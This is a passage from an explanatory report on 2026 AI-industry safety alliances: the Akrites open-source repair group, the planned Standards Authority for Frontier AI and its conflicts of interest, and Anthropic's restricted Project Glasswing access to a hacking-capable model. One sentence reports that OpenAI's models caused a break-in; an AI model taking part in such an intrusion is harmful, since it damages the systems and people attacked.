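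The two groups ask members to support different things. Akrites repairs open-source software, which closed AI developers use as much as anyone else. A company can lend it engineers without taking a position on whether AI models should be open. Nvidia took a clear position in its launch post, warning against relying on "a few opaque systems" for defence, and the companies that stayed away are the ones best known for selling closed models. OpenAI faced a further difficulty because its models had caused the break-in that Nvidia used as an example, and OpenAI had admitted this only six days before the launch.

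Disagreement about open models can't be the whole explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also wrote an open letter supporting open-source AI, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reported that OpenAI and Google had signed it. Anthropic was the one major exception. Signing a letter commits a company to much less than membership does, so OpenAI and Google may like the idea of open models but not want to join a group started by a powerful supplier. If so, the move to the Linux Foundation removed one of their objections.

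Akrites was due to begin work in September 2026. The Linux Foundation's announcement and the founders' open letter appeared before then, so they describe its plans rather than any repairs it has made. Akrites has a better chance than most alliances of proving its worth because its results are easy to count. It could publish how many flaws it fixed, how long each repair took and how many duplicate reports it spared maintainers, without revealing any flaw that is still secret.

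The number of repairs alone could overstate Akrites's contribution. Suppose it fixed 300 flaws in its first six months, but the maintainers would have fixed 250 of them without help. Its contribution would be the other 50, plus any time it saved on the 250. Comparing similar programs that did and didn't get its help would give a better estimate.

### The plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI

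Unlike any of these groups, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set rules for how developers test and report on their most advanced models. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) traced the idea to a 14 July proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He wanted a US-led body that would examine models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026).

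Leaders of all three companies wanted some outside control that summer, but they disagreed about what form it should take. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals in July. The table adds SAFA to that comparison, as its planners described it in September.

| Proposal | Model | Who would be in charge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The US aviation regulator | A federal agency | To block a model's release from the first day |
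| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator | A body that industry funds and the government oversees | Voluntary reviews at first, perhaps a condition for market access later |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum | To certify countries and companies, with access to models and markets as leverage |
| SAFA | FINRA | An industry body without government oversight | Not set out |

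SAFA is weaker than any of the three proposals because it lacks the government role they included. On 20 July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would take advice from industry. According to 李, summarising a report by The Information, the draft order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it went further.

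If this account is right, the chief executives of two companies outside the planned body helped to remove its strongest feature, though they had no vote in it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies planning the body had discussed a standards body before Amodei called publicly for joint testing and auditing on 12 September.

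The planners want SAFA to support outside testing of models before release and to write rules for reporting incidents. It would also turn the developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices and set qualifications for independent auditors. The planners have not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but 李 reports that some members of the working group doubt CAISI has the resources to do all of it.

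A SAFA laboratory could add capacity, but developers would be paying for the tests of their own models, and no public body would oversee the tester. If SAFA instead gave money or staff to CAISI, the developers would still pay, but a government agency would control the results.

The three companies approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive of SAFA, according to 金融界. Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and then advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Others the group was also discussing for the top posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, the investor David Friedberg and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

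The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. Both know a great deal about testing AI but could face conflicts of interest. Barnes founded and leads METR, a non-profit that evaluates models and might want to qualify as one of SAFA's auditors. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. They could recuse themselves from decisions that affect those organisations, but for Christiano that might include every ruling on an OpenAI model.

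Well-known outsiders at the top would help SAFA look independent, but its actual independence depends more on who can dismiss them and who approves the budget. The planners have not made either public.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the sharpest objection, alleging a "cartel" before the details of SAFA were known. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he adds that the same few companies would decide how fast the technology advances. One of the two precedents he cites for the charge is from 1985, when European carmakers won an exemption from competition rules by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for just anyone to sell and repair.

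His other precedent is closer to SAFA. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies for its capital rules, but it never published how another firm could qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings. Twenty-five years later there were only three agencies, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez simplifies the history slightly, because the Commission recognised several other agencies in between and mergers then reduced the number again. But SAFA would create the same conflict of interest if developers paid the auditors and also controlled who could become one. A published test that any auditor could take would avoid a closed list.

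Gomez has interests of his own. Cohere competes with the three planners, and it belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia, a much larger company, started without publishing any voting rules. But Cohere is free to ignore the tools that alliance offers. Customers or governments could come to require SAFA's standards before they buy a model, and Cohere would then have to meet them whether or not it had helped write them.

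Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have answered Gomez directly, but part of their plan could serve as a reply. SAFA would cover only models above some level of ability, so a small developer would be free of its tests until its models became powerful enough to be dangerous. 李 reports that the planners don't expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of evaluations.

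That answer is incomplete, because SAFA would also choose the threshold. If the planners set it just below their own models, the rules would apply to a challenger just as it began to compete with them. They could reduce suspicion by letting people with no stake in any developer set the threshold, and by publishing the measurements behind it. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will keep developers of open models from helping to write the standards. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding one.

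The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that the planners hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had apparently not announced a launch by early December, but the target date had not yet passed. SAFA had no standards, audits or members to judge it by.

### Project Glasswing and a decision by one company

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and Anthropic withheld it from general use. Meserole told Congress that it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking tests.

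Participants in Glasswing had no vote. Anthropic owned the model and decided who could use it. The programme started quickly because no competitor could delay it, and it was clear who was responsible if a participant misused the model. But a company that Anthropic left out had no board to appeal to. An excluded security firm might go weeks without a better tool that its competitors were using, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to favour its own customers, whether or not it did so.

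A vote among competitors would not necessarily have been fairer, because a board with a unanimity rule could have kept out more defenders than a single company acting in good faith. In the earlier example, six members each approve a proposal with a probability of 95%. If they voted on 50 applicants and admission had to be unanimous, about 37 would get in. If four votes were enough, nearly all of them would.

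The restricted period gave the selected organisations only about two months to prepare. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

Whether they needed that time depends on how far ahead Mythos was. Meserole argued that it roughly followed the trend. Researchers had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would reach 87% by early 2026, and Mythos scored 93%. That test doesn't cover hacking, but Meserole also pointed to earlier hacking results. In late spring 2025 researchers used the leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and by that August Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20. Neither count measures how far Mythos was ahead of other models at hacking.

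Meserole's point about the trend still matters for the alliances because, if developers could see such a model coming, they had time to agree on who should get early access and how an organisation could apply. OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A defender that wanted help from both companies had to satisfy each one separately.
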